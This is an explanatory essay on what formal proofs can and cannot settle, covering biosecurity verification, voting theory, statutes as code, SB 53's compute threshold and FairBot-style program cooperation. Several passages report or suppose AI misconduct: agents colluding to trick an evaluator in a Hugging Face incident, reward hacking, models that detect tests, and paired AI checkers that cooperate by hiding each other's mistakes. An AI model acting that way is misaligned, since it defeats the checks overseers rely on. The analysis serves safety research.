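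His last objection applies even if all the biological problems are solved. A buyer can run the proof checker on a laptop, but the proof is about the machine's design, and finding out whether the chips and wires match that design might mean taking the machine apart. Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a particular machine, so long as nobody has tampered with the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, and they list proving that it would detect every physically possible attack as an unsolved problem. This looks like the most tractable of the four objections because the engineering goal is clear, though hard to achieve.

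Dickson also predicted that AI would help with proofs well before it helped with models and data. So far he has been right about the proofs. The 2026 cell simulation still depended on years of laboratory measurements, and the team kept correcting it against new ones.

### Whether physics supplies the model

One of Omohundro's arguments in reply to Dickson is that biology is closer to mathematics than it looks, because physicists already have a complete formal theory of everyday matter. Quantum field theory and general relativity together predict the result of every experiment at energies below about 10^11 electronvolts, except in places such as the neighbourhood of black holes. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts, so the human body is well within this range. Engineers' models of fluids and solids rest on this theory through a series of approximations, and people have begun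 to write such models in Lean.

Another participant denied that the series exists in any usable form. He said that the approximations that work for optical fibres differ from those that work for friction, and that engineers mostly choose them by measuring things. For example, someone who knew quantum field theory perfectly but had never seen water freeze would have no idea how it freezes under high pressure. A third participant, who had a background in physics, sided with Omohundro. He argued that physicists know what each approximation leaves out, and that a hypothetical computer of unlimited power could calculate the freezing point of water from the basic equations. He guessed that real supercomputers can handle a nucleus of about two particles that way, far fewer than the 16 in an oxygen nucleus.

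But the same defender said he probably agreed with the sceptic about formal verification. They disagree about whether the known laws are complete, but a proof about a synthesis machine also needs equations for a cell that are simple enough to reason about, and error bounds that somebody can justify. Nobody in the exchange claimed to have either.

Omohundro's better argument is that a proof needn't simulate anything. For example, a few lines of algebra can limit how far a weight on a spring will ever move from its resting point. Suppose the weight has mass m and the spring has stiffness k. If x is the weight's displacement from the resting point, v its velocity and a its acceleration, then ma = −kx. The energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx². E changes at the rate v(ma + kx), which is zero, so E is constant. Since ½mv² can't be negative, ½kx² can't exceed E, and the weight never gets further from the resting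 point than √(2E/k).

A similar shortcut for infection would answer most of Dickson's second objection. But the spring has a shortcut because its equation is so simple, and biologists don't know of any quantity that could serve as E for a virus in a human body.

Tegmark and Omohundro also appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that if a claim holds in every mathematical structure that satisfies some axioms, then the claim can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that when a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. But the theorem implies only that an unprovable property fails in some structure that fits the axioms, and that structure may describe a body unlike any that exists. The lack of a proof can mean that the machine is dangerous, or just that the axioms leave out something true about people.

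Omohundro's other main point is that engineers can design a system to be easy to verify, so they don't need to be able to verify every possible system. This is right about the synthesis machine, and it is how the builders of seL4 succeeded, but it doesn't help with the human body, which nobody designed.

### Theorems that ask for less

Ammann's reply is to give up precision instead. An inexact model can still be useful if it errs only on the side of caution. For example, a model may be able to show that the temperature stays below 50 degrees, which is enough to prove that nothing melts, even if it can't predict what the temperature will be. Formal methods researchers call such a model a *sound over-approximation* because it allows for everything that can really happen, and usually for much that can't. It also doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions.

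For viruses, the idea is to check whether any protein encoded by the virus could pair with any protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. If no pair could, the virus can't infect a person. This answers the claim that only a full simulation would do, because instead of simulating a whole body for years, one would check a long but finite list of pairs, each involving a tiny patch of cell membrane.

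Ammann admits that the test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, and that the wider system of biological defence she sketches around it is beyond present capabilities. The theorem would cover infection, whereas the specification in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also mentions toxic chemicals. The model of how two proteins interact must flag every pair that does interact. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic of the approach, called it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations are feasible without being vacuous, meaning so cautious that they allow nothing useful. He asked for a demonstration and did not argue in that comment that they are impossible, but the burden of proof is on the people proposing them.

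Omohundro himself retreated to something simpler. He agreed that nobody can yet tell automatically whether a sequence is harmful, and suggested that a machine should make only sequences that a responsible body has approved and signed cryptographically:

`∀ s : Sequence, Makes machine s → Signed s`

Every term in the statement "the machine runs only jobs that a committee has signed" has a definition, or could have one after some work on the hardware. Proving this statement would be valuable because it would mean that nobody could persuade or hack the machine into running an unapproved job. But the proof would involve no biology. The committee would still use its own judgement to decide which jobs are harmful, so "harmful" would still lack a formal definition.

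Screening takes a similar approach. Roughly, a supplier compares each order with a list of sequences from known hazards and holds back anything too similar. SecureDNA, a screening project, keeps a database of short sequences from dangerous agents for this purpose. "Too similar" can be defined exactly, so one could prove that a machine refuses every order that meets the definition. Dalrymple and colleagues count synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens among the easier early goals. One defender of the paper complained, with some justification, that Dickson had attacked the hardest version of the proposal and passed over this easier one.

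Similarity to a listed sequence is a measurable, formally stated proxy for the ability to cause harm. A laboratory developing a vaccine may have an excellent reason to order a listed sequence, and a person then has to review the order. The proof would guarantee that the machine applies the list faithfully, but biologists would still have to judge whether the list is good and keep revising it as they learn more.

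### Where biology does without proofs, and where mathematics helps

Much of biology advances without proofs. A team looking for a protein that binds to a particular target can have an AI propose candidates, then make and test them in the laboratory.

Protein designers can succeed even if nine in ten of their candidates fail, because they only need to show that *there exists* a protein that binds. A safety guarantee for the synthesis machine must hold for *every* sequence, so one failure refutes it. No number of laboratory tests can establish such a guarantee when the possible sequences vastly outnumber the tests. Even a stretch of 100 letters has 4^100 possibilities, or about 10^60.

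Mathematics does help biologists when they can check its results against a living cell. The minimal-cell simulation reproduces several quantities measured in the laboratory, such as how long the cell takes to double and how many ribosomes (the structures that build proteins) it has. *Ten future challenges for synthetic biology* describes an earlier model, of a natural bacterium with about 500 genes, that could predict what happens when researchers delete a gene. Such a model can spare researchers many experiments even if some of its predictions are wrong, because they will test the most promising ones anyway.

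Sometimes it is enough to define part of a word's meaning exactly. *A Computational Approach to the Functional Screening of Genomes* (Chiarugi, Degano and Marangoni, 2007) tests whether a cell could live with only a certain minimal set of genes that other biologists had proposed. Without fully defining "alive", the paper assumes that any living cell must satisfy two conditions: its chemistry settles into a steady state, and it produces the material it needs to grow. The simulated cell didn't satisfy both, so the paper concludes that such a cell couldn't live. If the simulated chemistry is accurate, failing one necessary condition is enough to show this, whatever else life requires.

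## Governance: voting rules, statutes and compute thresholds

Biologists disagree about how to define life, but they can test a partial definition on cells that everyone agrees are alive. A city deciding where to build a freeway has no agreed examples of a good decision to test a definition against. Berkeley professors Horst Rittel (design) and Melvin Webber (city planning) made the best-known argument that nobody can state such problems exactly.

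### Wicked problems

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) call the problems of public policy "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil. They contrast these with "tame" problems, such as solving an equation, analysing a chemical compound or finding a checkmate in five moves, where the task is clear and so is whether somebody has completed it.

Rittel and Webber hold that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Poverty is their example. It means low income, at least in part. If people have low incomes because they lack skills, the problem lies in the schools, and if the cause is bad health, the problem lies in the clinics. Each description implies a remedy, so a planner can't finish describing the problem before looking for solutions. Mathematical models that search for the best plan don't avoid this. Somebody has to decide which plans the model considers,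 what constraints apply and how to score the plans, and Rittel and Webber call this "the wicked part of the problem".

There is also no test that shows whether a planner has succeeded. A freeway affects where people live and work for decades, and the later effects may outweigh the early ones, so there is no date on which to add up the results. The city can't build one as an experiment and then undo it. Known results can also support opposite conclusions. If a city hires more police officers and both arrests and crimes go up, supporters of the policy can say that crime would have risen even more without the extra officers. Repealing the laws that make acts such as car theft a crime, which Rittel and Webber mention as a way to cut crime on paper, would meet a target of "fewer crimes".

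Farrell and Hooker reply in *Design, science and wicked problems* (2013) that scientists' problems are wicked too. They trace all ten properties on Rittel and Webber's list to people's limited abilities, the complexity of the systems they deal with and the need for value judgements, all of which scientists face too. Alford and Head argue in *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2017) that wickedness comes in degrees, depending on how hard the problem is to understand and how deeply the people involved disagree.

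Both replies seem right. Rittel and Webber's tame problems are ones that somebody has already stated, and deciding what to state can be hard even in mathematics, which was Bob's complaint about MIRI's research. Rittel and Webber also grant that optimisation methods work once people have settled how to score a plan. So their argument rules out using a theorem to make a political decision for people, but it allows theorems about the methods people use to decide and about whether officials carry out the decision correctly.

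Rittel and Webber observe that social science has found no "social-welfare function" that would show which decisions are best for society. More than twenty years earlier, the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that one natural version of such a function can't exist.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three councillors have money for one project: a clinic (A), a library (B) or a park (C). The first councillor ranks A over B over C, the second B over C over A, and the third C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each project therefore loses to another by majority vote, so there is no overall winner. If the council votes on two projects at a time, the chair can get any result by choosing the order. A vote between A and B, followed by a vote between the winner and C, gives C. Starting with B and C gives A, and starting with C and A gives B.

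Suppose a voting rule treats all councillors alike and all projects alike, and ranks any two projects using only the councillors' preferences between those two. It must then respond in the same way to every two-to-one split, by favouring the majority's choice, favouring the minority's or declaring a tie. Favouring the majority produces the cycle above and favouring the minority reverses it, so the rule can avoid a cycle only by declaring a tie.

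The only remaining option is to declare ties. Suppose the third councillor switches to the second one's ranking, B over C over A. The council still splits two to one over A and B, and over A and C, so A ties with both. B and C must then tie with each other. But all three councillors prefer B to C, and a rule that ignores a unanimous preference is hard to defend.

Arrow reached the same result from weaker assumptions. His theorem is about any rule that turns the rankings of two or more voters (but finitely many) into a single group ranking of at least three options. The group ranking may contain ties but no cycles. No such rule meets all of these conditions:

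- It works whatever rankings the voters have.
- If every voter prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders X and Y.
- No voter is a dictator, meaning somebody whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

Proof checkers have accepted the theorem since at least 2009, when Tobias Nipkow published a formal version in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*. The theorem shows that the four conditions conflict, but people still have to choose which one to give up, and each choice has drawbacks.

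The council could give up the third condition and count points, with two for a first place and one for a second. Suppose three of the five councillors rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If those two come to dislike C more than A, and so rank B over A over C, A wins with 8 points to B's 7, although nobody has changed their ranking of A against B. Under this rule, a group can sometimes change the winner by proposing an extra project that has no chance of winning.

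Giving up the first condition is a smaller loss when the options lie on a line, such as a low, a medium and a high tax rate. If every voter has a favourite rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it, majority voting produces no cycles, provided the number of voters is odd so that no vote ends in a tie. The three councillors' preferences can't fit this pattern, because the project in the middle of the line would have to be nobody's last choice, and each project is somebody's. Another option is to count how strongly people feel, as John Harsanyi did in a theorem about adding up people's utilities, but then somebody has to find that out.

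A council that mostly votes on tax rates might reasonably choose a different voting rule from one that chooses between clinics and parks. Arrow's theorem doesn't settle who gets to choose the rule, which resembles ARIA's question of whose preferences a specification should reflect.

The theorem is still among the most useful results proved about government, because it means reformers can stop looking for a rule with all four properties. It also fits Bob's account, in which the main work is choosing which theorem to prove. Modern proofs take a page or two, and the larger step was to ask what any voting system at all could achieve instead of comparing particular ones.

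### Law written as code

Officials have to apply the rules a legislature adopts, sometimes to millions of people. Tax and benefit laws are often close to being computer programs. Under Section 121 of the US tax code, for example, a seller who has owned a home and lived in it for at least two of the past five years generally pays no tax on the first $250,000 of profit. For a married couple filing jointly, the limit can rise to $500,000 if at least one of them has owned the home for that long and both have lived in it for that long. So a single person who owns and lives in a house for three years, then sells it for a profit of $300,000, pays tax on $50,000.

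Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko's *Catala* (2021) introduces a programming language for statutes and uses this section of the statute as a test case. A Catala programmer copies out the law and writes the matching code directly beneath each article, so that a lawyer can compare the two. Legislators usually state a general rule and add exceptions later, sometimes many pages away. Catala lets the programmer do the same, attaching each exception to the rule it modifies. If two exceptions apply to one person and the law doesn't rank them, the program stops and reports a conflict instead of silently picking one.

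When Merigoux and colleagues translated the rules for French family benefits into a formal language, they found a bug in the official program that calculates them. Such translation can also expose choices that programmers made without anyone noticing, like those that *Rules, Computation and Politics* (2023) documents in the code for French housing benefits. Suppose a law grants a third of a €100 monthly fee, and a programmer decides when to round without asking anyone. Rounding every month gives €33.33, or €399.96 a year, while rounding once a year gives €400, a difference of €40,000 a year across a million households.

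With the law in this form, people can also state theorems about it. Let `net h x` be the amount household `h` has left each month after taxes and benefits if it earns `x` euros. One might want to prove:

`∀ (h : Household) (x y : ℕ), x ≤ y → net h x ≤ net h y`

A benefits law can be checked against the formal statement that earning more never leaves a household worse off. Suppose a benefit of €100 a month stops as soon as earnings pass €1,500. Ignoring tax, a household that earns €1,490 has €1,590, and a pay rise to €1,510 leaves it with €1,510. The statement is false for this law, and an AI could find the counterexample before parliament votes. Parliament might keep the cut-off anyway, since withdrawing the benefit gradually could cost more, but it would know that some pay rises leave households worse off. This looks like one of the best uses for a strong prover in government, because the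 law supplies most of the formal statement and the answer can change a decision.

A proof about code is much less useful if the code implements the wrong rule. Between 2015 and 2019, an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt looked for people who had been overpaid benefits, and it unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme often divided the person's annual income by 26 instead. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it while claiming. A proof that the program divided by 26 correctly would still have been valid, because the error was in the rule and not in the arithmetic.

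Many laws also contain words that no program can evaluate. Under section 121, people who sell before the two years are up can still get part of the tax break if they had to move because of "unforeseen circumstances". The regulations explain this as an event the seller "could not reasonably have anticipated". A program can't determine what counts as "reasonably", so an official reads the file and enters yes or no. A proof can then guarantee that the tax is right given the official's answer, but not that the answer is right.

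Legislators often choose such words deliberately, because they can't list every misfortune in advance. Officials can narrow the wording later. The same regulations list some events that always qualify, including divorce and the birth of twins, and leave the rest to be judged case by case. This seems sensible, and it means that a law can be partly formal. Legislators who want less room for argument can replace the vague word with a number, as when they set a speed limit instead of requiring people to drive at a reasonable speed.

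### California's compute threshold

California's legislators faced this choice when they wrote rules for the most capable AI models, the ones at the "frontier" of the technology. There is no agreed measure of how capable or dangerous a model is, so they used the amount of computation that goes into training it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model in a way that is almost a formula:

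`Frontier m ↔ Foundation m ∧ operations m > 10^26`

The symbol ↔ means "exactly when", and an operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (practice on tasks, with rewards for success) or other material modification by the developer. So if a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model counts as a frontier model. `Foundation` is vaguer, since it means that a model was trained on "a broad data set", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. This definition is easy to apply to a chatbot, but it could cause disputes about a large model built for biology.

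A compute threshold is useful to the legislature because a company can work out before training whether the law will apply. A common estimate for language models is six operations for each parameter (a number that training adjusts) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. By this estimate, a model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. A definition based on danger would be much harder to use. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. If the law covered only models that pose such a risk, each company would have to answer one of the hardest questions in the field to find out whether it had any duties.

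But the compute threshold is only a proxy for capability. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on how the company trains its models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of its 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the same day (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). The figures include reinforcement learning (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), so Anthropic counted operations in much the same way as the law does.

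The law can still cover Anthropic. Vladimir Nesov, an independent analyst who commented on that post, notes that the company's largest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations, and training one such model makes a company a "frontier developer". But several duties apply model by model. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents involving its frontier models within 15 days. For models below the threshold, SB 53 only encourages companies to report incidents. McCandlish says the threshold has already left one incident, involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, outside the rules. The law's whistleblower protections are broader, covering dangers from any foundation model that a frontier developer makes.

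The disclosure also weakens the case that outsiders can check the number. McCandlish says that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation Claude models take. Nesov had put one group of them at about 3 × 10^26 operations, and now thinks that some of those models fall below the threshold. Companies usually keep their figures secret from competitors, and SB 53 doesn't require them to include the figure in their transparency reports. An outside body with access to the training records could verify the count fairly easily, but without those records even a well-informed estimate can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

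Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, which McCandlish expects to affect his own company more than most. Lowering the threshold makes sense because covering a harmless model only makes the company publish some extra documents, while missing a dangerous one may keep the state from hearing about a serious incident. The heaviest duties fall only on companies with revenues above $500 million a year, so a lower threshold needn't burden small ones much. It would also need further changes as training methods improve. Nesov guesses that one of Anthropic's strongest models took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that newer methods could produce its equal with a third as many, which would put the newer model right at the current threshold of 10^26.

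OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different proxy, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects gains from more efficient methods. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan welcomed the data but objected that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later and can make a model far more capable. The figures he gave for OpenAI's models, which IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, show how much this omission matters. The capability scores in those figures come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

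| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan adds that such a limit could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what people want. Loss is also harder to compare between companies because, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it depends on the text used and on how each model splits words into tokens.

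Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies. This would probably track danger better than any single number. But a company can run the capability tests only after training a model, whereas it can estimate the number of training operations beforehand. A law can use that count to decide which companies must run the tests. SB 53 already does this in part, by requiring large developers above its compute threshold to publish the capability levels they treat as potentially catastrophic.

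The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". The department must favour definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before they start training and that outsiders can verify. It must also aim to cover models at the frontier, and the Claude figures suggest that this aim now conflicts with keeping the existing compute threshold. The department can only advise, so changing the threshold takes a new law. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state body set the threshold from 2027, according to the California Assembly's analysis. That would have been quicker, but it would have let unelected officials decide whom the law covers.

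Some of California's next proposals will be harder to reduce to a number. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that include a power to cap "recursive self-improvement". Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes this as an AI model being able to design its own successor "without human input". A cap that used those words would not apply if an AI proposed every experiment and wrote all the code but an engineer approved each step after a quick look, because the approval would count as human input.

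## Agent foundations: cooperation between programs that read each other's code

A phrase like "without human input" is hard to define partly because it has to fit whatever AI companies do. Researchers in agent foundations, MIRI's field, have more freedom because they define the idealised agents they study. One of their questions is whether two programs can cooperate when each has read the other's code. The question is completely formal, and almost everyone who guesses the answer gets it wrong.

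### The game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will choose. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

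Defecting raises a player's own score by 1 point and lowers the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. If they play only once, each does better by defecting, so both end up with 1 point when they could have had 2 by cooperating.

Now suppose the players are programs, and each receives the other's source code before it chooses. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this version in 2004. The simplest program that does well is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 2 points each. If one owner submits a different program instead, the remaining CliqueBot defects and the new program gets at most 1, so neither owner has a reason to switch.

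CliqueBot is fragile because it compares text. If somebody adds a comment to one copy, the two programs defect against each other, although they would otherwise behave the same way. A CliqueBot written in Python defects against one written in C++. Two companies that wanted their programs to cooperate would have to agree on every character in advance.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues looked for programs that respond to what the opponent does rather than how its code is written. Their program FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. PA can handle claims about programs because programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers.

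No opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates. FairBot cooperates only if it has found a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates too. As long as PA proves only true things about programs, the opponent then does cooperate. An opponent can therefore get at most 2 points against FairBot, not the 3 it would get by exploiting it.

What FairBot does against a copy of itself is much less obvious. Each copy will cooperate only after proving that the other will, so it seems that both will fail to find a proof and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question, and none gave the right answer with a valid argument on the first try.

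In fact the two copies cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □φ for the claim that the statement φ has a proof in PA, and PA ⊢ φ for the fact that PA proves φ. Since proofs can be encoded as numbers, □φ is itself a claim about numbers, and PA can reason about it. Löb's theorem is:

`If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.`

In words, Löb's theorem is that PA can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" (□φ → φ) only when it can prove φ itself. This holds even though PA's proofs are reliable. When φ is "0 = 1", □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA never proves 0 = 1, that is, that PA is consistent. So if PA could prove its own consistency, it could also prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

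The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Assume that PA proves □φ → φ.

1. A standard construction for self-reference gives a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → φ.
2. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then □ψ → φ has one too. PA can also check the proof of ψ line by line, so □ψ has a proof. Putting these together gives a proof of φ. Hence □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption □φ → φ, so □ψ → φ.
4. That is equivalent to ψ, so ψ now has a proof.
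5. PA can check this proof as well, which gives □ψ, and φ then follows by step 3.

To apply the theorem to FairBot, let φ be "FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself". If φ has a proof, FairBot's search will eventually find it, and FairBot will cooperate. PA can prove this implication, □φ → φ, from FairBot's few lines of code. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so both searches succeed and both copies cooperate.

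This argument does not require the two programs to have the same source code. If φ is "both programs cooperate", the argument also works for a FairBot written in Python and another written in C++.

### Proofs that fit on a computer

The FairBot of 2014 can't be run in practice because it searches through infinitely many possible proofs. If none of them proves that the opponent will cooperate, the search never ends and FairBot never defects. Critch's version, FairBot_k, checks only proofs of at most k characters and defects if none of them proves that the opponent will cooperate. Critch limits the number of characters rather than lines because a single line could be too long for any computer to store.

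Löb's theorem no longer guarantees cooperation, because a proof of cooperation might exist but be longer than k. If k is very small, both copies defect. Critch argued that the proof fits once k is large, because its length grows slowly enough as k increases. The length depends on k because the proof is about a program that contains the number k, but writing down k takes only about log k digits.

The longest part is step 2, where PA proves that it has a proof of ψ. If the proof of ψ has ℓ characters, proving that it exists generally takes more than ℓ characters. Critch thought it reasonable to expect the length of this second proof to be proportional to ℓ in a well-designed proof system, but didn't prove this.

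Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a claim p(k) about a number k. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most n characters", and let f be a function that grows fast enough compared with log k. The theorem is that if

`PA ⊢ for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)`

then there is some threshold beyond which PA proves p(k) for every k. For FairBot_k, p(k) is "FairBot_k cooperates with a copy of itself" and f(k) is just k. It follows that two copies cooperate whenever k is above the threshold.

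### The gap and the repair

The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published Critch's theorem in 2019. In July 2026 Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to audit a collection of open problems in the mathematics of AI safety, most of which another AI model had drafted. Levine (2026) reports in *Math for AI Safety* that while checking a problem about how long the proofs in Löb's theorem have to be, Sol found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem and proposed a repair. Critch posted a corrected hypothesis on X on 28 July. Levine credits the Lean proof of a version of the theorem, in a proof system built for the purpose, to the workshop paper *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (Duclaux et al., 2026).

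Levine calls the condition the theorem needs "internal domination". This seems to mean that f must grow fast enough and that PA must be able to prove it does, because the argument uses this fact inside PA.

A contrived example shows that the difference matters. Number all possible proofs in PA. Let p(k) be "none of the first k proofs ends in a contradiction", and let f(k) be k if p(k) is true and 0 if it is false. PA is consistent, so f(k) is always k, which grows fast enough. PA can also prove that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true, because if p(k) were false, f(k) would be 0, and no proof has 0 characters. So every condition in Critch's 2016 version holds. The theorem would then imply that PA proves "p(k) is true for all large k", and therefore proves its own consistency. Gödel showed that it can't, so the theorem as originally stated was false, and the problem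 was not just a missing step in its proof.

FairBot_k isn't contrived in this way, since PA can easily prove that k outgrows log k. The remaining task was to show, for some particular proof system, that PA can also prove a low enough limit on the length of the proof needed in step 2. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) did this in November, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, for PA with one extra axiom about the two actions. Critch had assumed that this length is proportional to ℓ, and they proved that it grows no faster than a multiple of ℓ^16. That limit is low enough for the argument, so the proof that two FairBots with large k cooperate no longer rests on an unproved assumption.

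The full formalisation has about 159,000 lines of Lean, of which 96,000 are for step 2. AI agents built on Claude wrote most of the code in about two months, but people designed the definitions and statements. To understand what the theorems mean, a reader has to read ten definitions, not counting those in an existing library of logic.

The work also corrected an example in a 2022 paper by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. The example was a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect". They expected it to cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but it defects against everybody. The statement "if I cooperate, you defect" is automatically true when the program doesn't cooperate. So if there is a proof that the program defects, there is also a proof of that statement, which makes the program defect. This is □φ → φ again, with φ as "the program defects",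 so by Löb's theorem the program defects whatever its opponent is.

CupodBot cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Although this sounds more trusting than FairBot's rule, two copies of CupodBot defect against each other when k is large, by the FairBot argument with the two actions swapped.

The 2022 paper left open what happens when FairBot_k meets CupodBot with the same k. Duclaux and colleagues settled this with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and in their proof system it also turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions. Since no program can exploit FairBot, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

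These cases count against Bob's claim that MIRI's researchers hardly ever had an exact statement that only needed a proof. Exact questions about tiny programs stayed open for four years, and one of the published answers was wrong. A proof-only AI would have been useful here, and could in principle have refuted the 2016 version of Critch's theorem. But the questions are small. Critch argues in the blog post *osgt is weird* that such results matter mainly because they show how counterintuitive the subject is. He wants much more research on it before people build many agents that can read and write code.

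### How large k has to be

Nobody knows how large k must be before two FairBots cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that a threshold exists but didn't calculate it. Their upper bound on the length of step 2 grows as the 16th power of log₂ k. Even ignoring all constants, that doesn't fall below k until k is about 2^108, or 3 × 10^32 characters. The true threshold could be far lower, because step 2 may be much shorter than the bound.

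Even a modest k would make FairBot impractical to run as written. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10^130 texts of 100 characters, and FairBot must be certain to find any proof among them. An AI prover that finds most short proofs is not an exact substitute, because the step from "φ has a proof" to "FairBot cooperates" relies on a search that never misses one. Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcome of each match by proving what the programs would do, without running them.

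Levine's open problem is to find an explicit formula for the maximum length of the shortest proof of φ, given the number of characters in a proof of □φ → φ. A polynomial with known constants would let an engineer calculate what limit to give FairBot. Levine suggests starting with a proof system much weaker than PA, where a computer could actually run the searches and record the smallest k at which cooperation appears.

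### Running the other program instead

Today's AI systems are trained networks that don't decide what to do by searching for proofs. There is a large model gap between FairBot, a few lines of handwritten code, and a network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The theorem applies more directly to short programs that people might put in charge of one narrow decision, such as whether to release a payment.

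AI agents can also cooperate without any such proof. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to get information for others. Löb's theorem explains that behaviour poorly, because there is no sign that the agents proved anything about one another's code.

Some researchers prefer programs that run the opponent's code and respond to the result. They argue that this approach is more robust than the proof-based one and easier to understand. If each program always starts by simulating the other, neither ever finishes. To avoid this, each program acts without simulating anything in a small proportion of cases.

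For example, suppose a program cooperates outright 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. When two such programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. This takes 20 runs on average. Every program in the chain then copies that choice, so the two players always cooperate. An opponent that always defects gets 3 points in 5% of games and 1 point in the rest, an average of 1.1, much less than the 2 it could get by cooperating.

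Unlike FairBot, this program is sometimes exploited, but only 5% of the time, and it needs no logic. It also suits trained networks better, because anyone with a copy of a network can run it, even if they can prove very little about it. But twenty nested runs of a large model could take a lot of compute. Also, an opponent that can tell a simulation from the real game can cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to AI models that detect when somebody is testing them. FairBot avoids this problem because its proof is about the real game.

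### Cooperation that people don't want

The formal statement of the Prisoner's Dilemma includes only the players' payoffs, so it doesn't settle whether their cooperation is good overall. Suppose a company has two AI systems check each other's work and rewards each for reporting the other's mistakes. Both might do better if neither reported anything. "Cooperating" would then mean keeping quiet, and a proof that the two systems cooperate would be a proof that the checks fail.

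Duclaux and colleagues focused on how much the programs need to know about each other. They gave each of eight simple programs, including FairBot, only partial information about which of the eight it was facing. A program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. They then simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common.

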